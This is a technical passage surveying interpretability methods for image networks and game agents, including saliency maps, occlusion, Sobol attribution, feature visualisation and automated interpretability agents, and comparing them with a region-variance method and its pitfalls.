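Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on the correct labels with maps from networks that had memorised over 95% of a set of shuffled labels. If a map stays the same in these tests, it can't explain anything the network learned.

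The maps from plain gradients changed in both tests, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, stayed the same even as the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

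With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores lost their relation to the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible after many more layers had been randomized. The outline persists partly because the formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. For two fillings of the region, the map could likewise show the outline of their difference almost regardless of the unit, even though the scores would still add up to the correct total.

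Later work has made these tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, because they highlighted the object that mattered and gave clearly different maps for a random network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the test with random weights and again found that plain gradients were among the methods whose maps changed most. But it points out that sensitivity to the weights doesn't make a map faithful to the network, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Larger networks don't reliably produce better explanations either, judging by *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

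The region method is unlikely to fail the way Guided Backpropagation did, because it uses the network's actual activations. But even in an untrained network, many units respond to the region because it lies in their receptive fields. Running the same fillings through an untrained copy would show how much of a ranking is due to the architecture alone.

### A test with a known answer

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network relies on. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a set of images for which this is known. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other always contains the same pattern of lines, which carries no information about the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the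 bottom.

The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blacking out the uninformative block almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both that block and the digit. The gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool them) highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was highlighting places where the digit appeared in other images, an effect they call *feature leakage*. To test this, they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top. On these images, the gradients of normally trained networks highlighted only the digit.

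They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. In the smallest example, the input is ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, either 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The proof concerns an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer that separates the two labels by the largest possible margin. At least one such network has equally large gradients for all five positions where the label can appear, and zero gradients for the other five. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

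Whether the gradient is wrong depends on the question being asked. A network could solve the small task by adding the first five numbers. If the label is in position 2, the gradient at position 4 is still 1, which is correct because putting a 1 or −1 there would change the sum. The gradient shows that the network is sensitive to position 4, although nothing in position 4 affects this particular answer.

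Region variance would give either answer, depending on the fillings. In BlockMNIST, swapping the pattern of lines for a black block would probably produce little variance in the network's output, since this swap hardly ever changes its predictions. Filling the same block with handwritten digits would probably produce a lot. The region method has the advantage that the researcher chooses the fillings and so knows what the variance measures.

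Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary images. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the pixels with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. On two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the small-gradient pixels gave better accuracy when they kept less than 40% of each image. For a simpler network that read house numbers, the large-gradient pixels gave better accuracy, as one would expect.

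This is a serious problem for reading saliency maps as maps of importance. However, the new networks show which pixels contain useful information, and the original network may have used different ones. All these experiments also concern class scores, and gradients of units in early layers may behave better because those units are closer to linear.

### Methods between gradients and region variance

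Several methods start from a unit or output, like gradient-based attribution, but make large changes to the image, like the region method. *Occlusion* covers one patch at a time, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used it to measure the receptive fields of single units. For each unit, they chose the images that activated it most and covered part of each image with a random 11-by-11-pixel patch, moving it 3 pixels at a time to make about 5,000 copies per image. They mapped the change in the unit's activation at each position, centred the maps on the unit's location, and averaged them.

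The measured receptive fields were much smaller than the architecture allows. In the last pooling layer of a scene-recognition network, units could in theory depend on a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured fields averaged 72 pixels wide, about 14% of the area. So although theoretical receptive fields rule out very few units in late layers, many of the remaining units may respond only weakly to any given region.

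Occlusion experiments can also find which units respond to a given region. Every run produces the activations of all the units, so the 5,000 occluded copies of one image give a table of activation changes, with one row per unit and one column per patch position. Each row is a unit's occlusion map, and each column can rank the units by their response to one patch, although it compares only two fillings, the original content and the random patch. Researchers should choose the images without regard to any unit, because if an image already activates a unit as much as possible, covering part of it will mostly lower the activation, and increases won't show up.

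*Prediction difference analysis* replaces a patch with many samples of plausible content, instead of a single cover, and compares the network's original output with its average output over the samples. If a unit's activation is 4 on the original image and 0 and 8 on two samples, the difference is zero, even though the unit responds to the patch. Region variance avoids this cancellation. The two methods are closely related, though. If each filling is used as the original in turn, the mean of the squared differences is exactly the variance over the fillings.

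The closest relative is the Sobol attribution method that Fel and colleagues developed. It divides one image into regions and gives each a random number *M* between 0 and 1. Each region's pixels then become

*M* × (original value) + (1 − *M*) × (baseline value)

so a region with *M* = 1 is unchanged and one with *M* = 0 shows only the baseline, such as black. After running many such images, the researchers calculate each region's total Sobol index for the class score. This is the same formula as region variance divided by total variance. The fillings, however, are faded versions of one picture's content, and the surroundings are faded versions of the same picture.

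Fel and colleagues emphasise that their method captures interactions, which occlusion can miss. Suppose a unit gives 1 if either eye of a cat is visible and 0 if neither is. Covering one eye at a time has no effect, so neither eye would appear important in an occlusion map. If each eye is instead visible half the time, independently of the other, the total index of each is 2/3. In a photograph of a lynx, Fel and colleagues found that the tips of its ears mattered only in combination with an eye. The region method could also miss the importance of an eye if the other eye were visible in all the surroundings.

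All these methods, including region variance, depend on what the researcher puts in place of the original pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about tests that judge saliency maps by altering the image. The results of those tests depend on the size of the altered patches and what replaces them, among other choices.

### Attribution through hidden layers

Attribution can also score activations inside a network instead of pixels. One team applied this to a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The network estimates its chance of success at every step, and the team used attribution to look for the activations in a middle layer that raised or lowered this estimate.

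They used integrated gradients with zero activations as the baseline. If *F* turns the layer's activations *a* into the estimate, each activation's score is

*aᵢ* × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*αa*)/∂*aᵢ* d*α*

The scores add up to *F(a)* − *F*(0). The team approximated the integral with ten steps and then grouped channels whose scores tended to occur together. The groups corresponded to recognisable things such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. In one image, ten activations accounted for over 80% of the total absolute score.

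To check the buzzsaw group, they changed the next layer's weights to block the group's signal. The agent then failed because of a buzzsaw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other kinds of failure didn't increase. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed in 32.2% of levels, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

Some scores also had an unexpected sign, such as positive scores for buzzsaws. The team's best guess was that this came from correlations in the game. For example, if a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of a level, the network could add 1% to its estimate for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both add 2% in total, so the sign of the wall's score is weak evidence of whether walls are good for the agent.

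Gradient-based attribution scores measure an activation's effect on the output, whereas region variance measures the region's effect on an activation. A researcher could combine them by replacing the zero baseline with the layer's activations for a different filling of the region. The scores would then divide the change in output among the units. A unit would score zero if its activation were the same for both fillings or if it had no effect on the output.

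### Choosing between them

| Method | The researcher chooses | Runs of the network | Finest detail in the image | Images to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A unit and an image | One forward and one backward | Single pixels | None |
| Integrated gradients | A unit and two images | Ten or more forward and backward | Single pixels | A baseline |
| Occlusion | A unit and an image | About 5,000 forward for small patches | One patch | Covered copies, made automatically |
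| Sobol attribution | An output and an image | *N*(*d* + 1) forward for *d* regions | One region | Faded copies, made automatically |
| Region variance | A region | *n* × *m* forward, for all units | The whole region | Fillings and surroundings |

The *N* for Sobol attribution is the number of random starting points. With 100 regions and 32 starting points, it needs 3,232 runs.

Saliency maps work better when a researcher doesn't know which part of a puzzling image to examine. In one CoinRun level, the network's estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Attribution through the hidden layer traced this to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network had mistaken for a coin. The region method could have confirmed the mistake, but only after someone suspected the shape. Gradient-based attribution also suits large collections of photographs, for which making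 realistic replacements for a region by hand would take too long.

Region variance is better when the researcher already knows the region and wants to search thousands of units for a response to it. It handles large, discrete changes that gradients can miss, and it doesn't need access to gradients. Games are especially convenient because their software can draw any object in any square. For photographs, making the images by hand probably takes the most work.

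The methods also work well in sequence. A researcher can rank the units by region variance, then compute integrated gradients between two fillings of the region for the top ten. This takes little compute for so few units and shows which pixels in the region each one responds to. Ordinary saliency maps for the same units can reveal strong sensitivity to pixels outside the region, which may mean the surroundings in the original test were too similar.

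## How does it compare with feature visualisation?

Saliency maps and region variance both describe how a unit behaves around particular images, such as a few dozen mazes. Feature visualisation instead looks for whatever activates the unit most, perhaps a curve or a dog's face.

One way to find it is to start with a picture of random noise *x*, compute the derivative of the unit's activation *a* with respect to each pixel, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

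*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*

Here *η* is a small step size, and the program repeats the step many times. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, this resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The process may reach only a local maximum, so a different starting image can produce a different picture.

Without further constraints, the picture often fills with repetitive patterns and fine-grained noise. Researchers therefore add *regularisation*, which favours more natural-looking images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists several kinds, such as limiting the differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring the image, and making the result robust to small shifts. Regularisation makes the pictures easier to read, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that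 hand-designed constraints may add biases from outside the network.

The other way is to search a large set of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. These *dataset examples* contain a lot besides what the unit responds to. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Many of the strongest examples for one unit were photographs of clocks, so someone could easily have mistaken it for a clock detector. Optimised pictures are better in this respect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) argues that they give causal evidence, since each pixel moved away from the initial noise only because this raised the activation.

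### What the maximum leaves out

Suppose a unit's activation is 2 when a certain square of the maze holds floor or a key, and 4 when it holds cheese or a gem. A checkerboard pattern elsewhere in the image raises the activation to 50. Feature visualisation would show checkerboards, without revealing that the unit responds to the square. Varying only the square would reveal that response, with an activation variance of 1.33, but not the response to checkerboards.

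If the mazes never contain checkerboards, the unit's activation stays between 2 and 4 in practice, and the visualisation is misleading. But one unusual picture can also make the region method misleading. Say the surroundings variance is normally 0.1, so the variance ratio is about 13. If 1 of the 50 surroundings contains a checkerboard that holds the activation at 50 whatever is in the square, the surroundings variance rises to about 44 and the ratio falls to 0.03. A visualisation would explain this drop.

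A visualisation also doesn't show which part of a given maze the unit is sensitive to. If the optimisation raises a channel's average over all positions, the preferred pattern may appear anywhere in the picture, often in several places.

Cammarata and colleagues checked whether the maximum was a good guide to one curve detector's ordinary behaviour. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, but some simple drawings of curves raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Without seeing the activations, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 photographs from across the unit's range into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The first two groups made up about 55% of the unit's *expected value*, which weights each activation level by how often it occurs.

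The researchers think the rest came from labelling errors and noise, and attribution revealed faint curves in some images labelled as unrelated. The visualisation was therefore a fairly good guide to this unit, but they needed ordinary photographs to find that out.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

If a visualisation shows what causes a unit to activate, it should help people predict how hiding part of an image changes the unit's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) tested this on 18 channels from nine layers of InceptionV1, averaging each channel's activation over its spatial positions.

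For each channel, participants saw two copies of a photograph that activated it strongly. Each copy had a 90-by-90-pixel square covered by a plain colour, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference material:

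- nine optimised pictures
- nine strongly activating photographs
- a mixture of the two
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no reference images

The main results come from 250 online participants, 50 per condition, who passed checks for attention and understanding. Participants were right 60% of the time without references, 67% with optimised pictures, and 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference. All four kinds improved accuracy significantly, but none was significantly better than another.

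Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so inattention or inexperience can't explain much of the result. Simple rules did nearly as well as the visualisations. Always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied pixels.

These results are disappointing for feature visualisation, especially since the researchers chose the two positions with the largest and smallest effects, though participants tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger. The experiment covered only a few units, one network, one visualisation method and one size of square. People may also learn other useful things from the pictures.

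Running the network on both copies answers this particular question, though, and is how Zimmermann and colleagues knew which choices were correct. The region method does the same thing with many fillings instead of one plain square.

### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone can change a unit's visualisation to almost anything without changing how the network handles photographs. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that is 99.49% accurate at distinguishing photographs from the images that occur during optimisation. The altered unit copies the original unit when the input is a photograph, and a decoy unit when the input looks like a visualisation in progress.

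The switch uses two gates, one for each signal. The classifier makes one gate subtract a huge number from its signal. Negative totals are then set to zero, which blocks that signal. With a suitable decoy, the visualisation became the Mona Lisa. Another version shuffled the visualisations of the whole last layer, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick needs no classifier. Optimised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues added a signal that appears only at those higher levels. All 512 channels in one layer of ResNet-50, another image-classification network, then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

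Neither trick would affect region variance if the test images were ordinary photographs. But someone could in principle build a similar circuit that detects pasted fillings by their visible seams.

The researchers also found a mismatch in an unaltered network, InceptionV1. They compared how photographs and visualisations of the same class, such as crocodiles, activated each layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Photographs and visualisations of the same class scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and higher in later layers. The two kinds of image can therefore lead to the same label through largely different activations. This test used only visualisations of the final class units, and those of earlier units may behave differently.

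In an ordinary ResNet-50, 156 channels (0.69%) were zero for every training image, yet their feature visualisations looked much like those of other channels. If the test images were photographs, these channels would have zero region variance, and the researcher would discard them as dead.

### How little the extremes determine

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's extremes is not enough to predict its other values. Let *f* be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They assume that a perfect visualisation method gives the images that minimise and maximise *f*, along with the value of *f* for each.

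Without using the images at all, one can predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations every time. The error is then never more than

(*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ) / 2

The theorem shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same four facts for which the rule's worst error is at least this large. This remains true even if we know that *f* is a neural network, consists of linear pieces, or only increases.

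For example, take two units that respond to a single brightness between 0 and 1. The first unit's activation rises steeply to 0.98 by brightness 0.1, then slowly to 1. The second's rises slowly to 0.02 by brightness 0.9, then steeply to 1. Both have a minimum of 0 at brightness 0 and a maximum of 1 at brightness 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at brightness 0.5, the first unit's activation is about 0.99 and the second's is about 0.01.

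A second theorem shows that the four facts can't guarantee a correct answer even about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The main exceptions are very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line with one input.

These theorems concern guarantees, so they don't show that predictions are usually bad. Real units may be much easier to predict than the worst possible ones. The same kind of argument applies to region variance, since measuring a unit's activation for four fillings doesn't determine its activation for a fifth, but the researcher can measure the fifth.

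Geirhos and colleagues don't consider feature visualisation a dead end. They suggest building networks with simpler units, and found some early evidence that this could help. People found units easier to interpret when the first few steps of the optimisation followed a straighter path, although the correlation between turning angle and interpretability was modest (−0.36).

### Newer visualisations

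More recent methods produce much clearer pictures. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, adjusts the generated image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, rather than maximising the activation. The reference images are photographs of the class for an output unit, or strongly activating patches for a hidden unit.

To compare two distributions, the program sorts each channel's activations for the generated and real images, then penalises the differences between the sorted lists. This discourages a picture full of repeated eyes, because such a picture would produce far more high activations in an eye-detecting channel than a real face does. For hidden units, the method also gives less weight to activations that have little effect on the unit, such as those for grass behind a bird.

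A separate network that matches images with text recognised the correct class in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures for ResNet-50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% and 6.7% of pictures from two older methods. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately.

But a recognisable picture doesn't necessarily help people predict what a unit will do. The participants rated and described pictures but didn't have to predict the effect of changing an image. VITAL's reference images for hidden units also come from the top of each unit's range, so VITAL would probably still show checkerboards for the unit described earlier.

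*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a related problem in a model that predicts brain activity. Optimising images for a brain area that responds to faces produced face-like pictures from different starting points, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activity. The paper recommends inspecting the results of several runs instead of automatically choosing the image with the highest predicted activity.

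### Three tools on the same networks

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) used visualisations, hand-edited images and probes to study networks that predict the reward in CoinRun. Each network receives two consecutive frames and should predict 10 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. On new frames from ordinary play, the two main networks had mean squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

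Visualisations from random noise produced predicted rewards of 200 to 1,200, far above the true maximum of 10. They showed sharp, high-contrast shapes that stayed in the same place in both frames but changed from pink to cyan. Plain pink followed by plain cyan didn't produce a high prediction, so the network wasn't responding only to the colours.

Filan also started the optimisation from real frames in which the agent reached the coin. A fuzzy blob appeared around the agent and the coin and gradually spread. The agent is always in the centre of the frame, so the network might have been sensitive only to the centre. But when Filan moved the agent and the coin to one side, the blob followed them.

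These pictures looked noisy, so Filan tested pure random noise. When both frames were the same random image, the network with more training predicted an average reward of 70.5.

Filan found a different mistake using hand-edited images. Both networks predicted about 9.7 on average for 16 scenes in which the agent reached the coin. Moving the agent and coin to the left reduced the averages to 6.0 and 7.6. Placing the coin above the agent, so that the agent jumped up to it, reduced them to 0.15 and 0.3, although the correct answer was still 10. Other edits, such as replacing the coin with an enemy or painting the background in the coin's colours, didn't seem to cause mistakes.

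Feature visualisation was unlikely to find this mistake because it searches for images with high predictions, and here the prediction was too low. Correcting the mistakes that visualisation does find didn't help either. Filan trained another network on its own high-scoring visualisations, labelled as worth 0. That network then predicted almost no reward for random noise, but it still predicted only 0.03 when the coin was above the agent.

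Finally, Filan trained linear probes to estimate the distance between the agent and the coin from each layer's channel averages. On frames with the coin in view, the best probe for the less-trained network used the third of its five convolutional layers. It had a mean squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for always guessing the average distance and 1.85 for a probe on a random network. The probe on the last convolutional layer had an error of 1.82, barely better than guessing the average.

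Filan concluded that the networks lack a good linear representation of the distance between the agent and the coin. This seems plausible, but channel averages discard much of the information about position, and a network can detect that the two are touching without computing how far apart they are. Even when Filan trained networks on a simpler task, predicting the average distance between dots of the same colour, the probes removed only about half of the error. Those networks weren't very accurate, which may explain the probes' poor results.

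Filan said the tools were less informative than one might hope and did not give a solid understanding of how the networks work. Region variance could have linked the edits to the hidden layers. Filan recorded only the predicted reward for the edited images, but the same runs produce every hidden activation. One could find the channels that distinguish a coin beside the agent from one above it by varying a region large enough to contain both the agent and the coin.

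### Turning a ranking into a tuning curve

Region variance measures how much a unit responds to the region, but not which content activates it most. Suppose one unit's activations are 0, 2, 4 and 6 as the square gets brighter, and another's are 4, 0, 6 and 2. Both have a region variance of 6.67, because variance ignores the order of the values. Plotting activation against brightness shows that the first unit's activation rises steadily with brightness and the second unit's doesn't.

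Such a plot is a *tuning curve*, a standard tool in neuroscience. Its points are the column means that the region method already records. Drawing a separate line for each set of surroundings is also useful. For the gated unit with rows 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 4, 0, 4, the average curve is 0, 2, 0, 2, which matches neither row.

If the fillings are distinct objects, a bar chart with one bar per object works better than a curve. The four activation levels of a channel in the Heist agent are in effect a tuning curve of this kind.

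Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and curvature. Each unit responded most strongly around one orientation, and less as the curve turned away from it. To check that the units weren't responding to any shape at that orientation, they also drew corners and gradually rounded them. The activations increased as the corners became more like curves.

The plots also showed that some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations, which a single score would not show. A researcher who tried only four orientations could therefore get a very different variance by shifting each of them slightly.

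*High-Low Frequency Detectors* applied the same approach to units that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth texture on the other, varying the boundary's angle and the difference in detail between the two sides. Gorton (2024) later made the curve plots for sparse autoencoder latents in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Some latents responded to orientations that none of the known curve-detecting units covered.

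Gorton also collected photographs from ten evenly spaced intervals between zero and the highest activation, because looking only at the strongest examples can be misleading. Sampling this way would work well after a region ranking. For the unit that reaches 4 with a gem and 50 with a checkerboard, photographs from the lowest interval would show what else produces an activation of about 4, and the visualisation would show the checkerboards. The researcher could then put the objects from the lowest interval in the region and add them to the tuning curve.

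### Automating the edits

Some systems now design this kind of experiment themselves. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which gives a vision-language model tools to find photographs that strongly activate a unit, generate and edit images, and run them through the network under study. In one experiment MIT describes, MAIA considered whether a unit responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. It then added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the unit's activation rose.

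*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a later system built on the same loop. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA generates new images to test it and runs more experiments if the results don't fit.

These agents were not always reliable. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o, about 10 units in one network and 20 in another had no description after the first attempt. The open models the researchers tried often failed to write working code. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) included a MAIA-style agent with a shorter prompt for models that run locally.

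*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that MAIA and similar methods concentrate on images that strongly activate a unit, although the unit may have no clear function even for those images. The 2-to-4 unit illustrates the same gap, and an agent that begins with checkerboards may never try a gem.

The agents also study one unit at a time. *AnyBottle*'s agent has up to 25 rounds per unit and is told to try one to three prompts or edits in each experiment, which probably comes to a few dozen images. A researcher who starts with a region could instead have an agent propose the fillings and a program paste them in, so that the surroundings stay the same. The same images could then be used for every unit.

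## When does it pick the wrong units or miss the right ones?

The ranking depends on which fillings a person or agent proposes. Suppose a unit measures only how much brighter the pasted square is than the floor around it. The floor has a brightness of 0.2 and the four objects have average brightnesses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the activations are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The unit could rank highly, even though four plain grey squares with the same brightnesses would produce the same activations. If the researcher first adjusts the objects to the same average brightness, the unit's region variance drops to zero.

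### Fillings that differ in the wrong way

Differences in contrast can mislead in the same way as differences in brightness, so it helps to match the fillings on both. Another check is to scramble each object's pixels, which destroys its shape but keeps its brightness and contrast. If a unit's activation varies as much across the scrambled objects as across the intact ones, the unit probably isn't responding to what the objects are.

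Pasting also leaves a seam. Variance only measures differences between fillings, so a seam that looks the same in every test image adds little to it. The unedited picture is a poor filling because it is the only one without a seam.

Networks can be sensitive to seams. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) describes object detectors that performed poorly after training on pictures with pasted objects, even though the seams looked subtle. Training on several copies of each scene, with the object's edge blended differently in each, raised their score by 8 points compared with no blending. To apply this idea to the region method, one can paste each filling with several kinds of blending, average the activations over the blends, and then calculate the variance.

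### Black squares and generated fillings

It is hard to blank out part of an image without the blank itself affecting the network's output. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of photographs and ran them through a ResNet-50. When the patches covered half of each image, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares.

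*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a similar error in a network that had correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". When black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan, the network changed its label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

These experiments covered large parts of the image, and one small black square may do less harm. But a single odd filling can dominate the variance. If a unit's activation is 1 for three objects and 9 for a black square, its region variance is 16, compared with zero without the black square.

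Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by fitting a small linear layer to the network's final outputs. This takes little compute and works well for labels, but it can't help with hidden units, because the network computes their activations before the final outputs. Jain and colleagues found that retraining the network on partly covered images also reduces the bias, but then the researcher is studying a different network.

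A more general solution is to fill the region with plausible content. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) did this with a generative model in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, because blurred or noisy patches don't look like real images. The same approach could produce many fillings for the region method.

Filling the region with generated content can also change the rest of the image. Many current image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, and decompressing it causes small pixel changes everywhere. According to *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025), blending two compressed pictures also produces visible seams and shifts the colours of the whole image.

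Background changes can matter even when they are too small to notice. Copying the original pixels back, the remedy mentioned earlier, confines the differences to the edited area, according to *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026). Detectors did no better than chance on images from RePaint, an older generator that works directly on pixels and leaves the background alone, so they had apparently been relying on changes to the background. Copying the pixels back is much quicker than using RePaint, which takes about 9 minutes per small image on an older graphics card, or 150 hours for 1,000 test images.

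### Properties that never vary

The method can also miss a relevant unit if the fillings are too similar. A unit that detects keys of any colour might have an activation of 6 for each of four differently coloured keys, so its region variance would be zero. Adding a filling of bare floor or a gem would reveal it. Listing the properties that might matter (presence, colour, shape, size, orientation) before the experiment, and checking that each one varies across the fillings, helps avoid this problem.

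The method can also miss a unit that responds to a pattern only at certain positions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a first-layer feature that responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches into which the network divides each picture. Someone who always pasted the corner in the same place could miss this feature, but shifting the corner by a few pixels would reveal it.

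An experiment with CoinRun shows that unusual test images can hide something that matters in ordinary ones. Researchers studied an agent that had learned to reach the end of each level rather than the coin, its intended goal. They used altered levels both to choose the most important directions (combinations of channels) in a layer and to measure how much each direction contributed to the agent's estimate of success.

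A commenter pointed out that a direction for coins might still have contributed to the estimate, but too weakly in the altered levels to be chosen. They suggested choosing the directions in the original levels and then measuring them in the altered ones. The altered levels also came from a different version of the game, which lacked the grey squares that the agent had seen in the top-left corner during training.

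The same precaution suits the region method. A researcher studying how units respond to a strange object can first rank the units using familiar objects, then track the highest-ranked ones when the strange object appears. Otherwise, a unit that stops responding to the strange object drops out of the ranking, and the researcher misses the change.

### A control region

Pasting the same fillings into a second square, away from the first, helps distinguish a response to the region from a response to pasted objects in general. A channel with a region variance of 5 in the first square and 0.1 in the second depends on where the object is. If both variances are 5, the channel responds to the object in either place. The test works best with whole channels, since a unit at a single position may respond more to the nearer square because of its receptive field.

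Another control is to check units that shouldn't respond. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to make pairs of bird pictures that differ in one property, such as whether the breast is plain or spotted. They checked the results with a classifier and corrected failures by hand. Features they had matched to the unchanged properties stayed stable, which is good evidence that the edits changed little else.

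### Responses that spread across the image

A local change to the image can affect units far from it. In the last layers of a ResNet-50, a unit's receptive field is 483 pixels wide, according to *Vision Transformer for Small-Size Datasets* (2021), while the input is usually 224 pixels wide.

*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room. An object detector then changed its labels for other objects that the elephant didn't touch, and stopped detecting some objects. Units that detect a chair could therefore have a high region variance for a square that contains no part of the chair.

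Some kinds of normalisation spread changes even further. Instance normalisation subtracts a channel's average over all positions and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 2, 0 and 2 at four positions. The average and standard deviation are both 1, so the second value becomes (2 − 1)/1, or 1. If a new filling raises the first value from 0 to 8, the average and standard deviation both become 3. The second value is still 2 before normalisation, but it is now (2 − 3)/3, or about −0.33, afterwards.

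Batch normalisation, which is more common in image classifiers, doesn't do this in test mode, because it uses fixed averages from training. In training mode, it makes each image's activations depend on the other images in the batch, which is another reason to check the mode before recording.

Global pooling averages each channel over its positions, so every later unit can depend on the region. The average may not show where the change happened, as in the earlier example of the moving cheese.

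Mapping region variance by position in every layer is the simplest way to see how a response spreads. If the variance is high only near the region in early layers and appears elsewhere in later ones, the distant units are probably receiving information about the region from other units.

### Vision transformers and background patches

The method needs particular care with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. In every layer, a step called attention lets each token take in information from all the others, so after the first such step a unit in any token can respond to any part of the image.

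In practice, tokens may depend mostly on their own patches, though some behave very differently. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) found that a token was most sensitive to its own patch and slightly sensitive to the others.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. In the largest version, about 2% of the tokens had a norm (the square root of the sum of a token's squared values) roughly ten times that of the rest. These tokens came mainly from plain background patches that looked like their neighbours.

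The large tokens contained less information about their own patches and more about the whole image. A simple classifier identified a patch's position from its token 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for large ones. Accuracy at identifying a car's model from one token was 10.8% for ordinary tokens and 85.2% for large ones. The network seems to use patches with little content of their own to store information about the rest of the image.

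This could easily mislead someone using the region method. If the region contains a car and the token for a patch of empty sky stores information from other patches, units in that token may respond strongly to changes in the car. The response is real, but a map of the highest-ranked units would highlight the sky.

If the region is a piece of plain wall that the network uses to store information, pasting an object over it could make the network use another patch instead. Units in both patches' tokens would then change, whatever the object was. Filling the region only with objects, never with bare wall, should reduce this problem.

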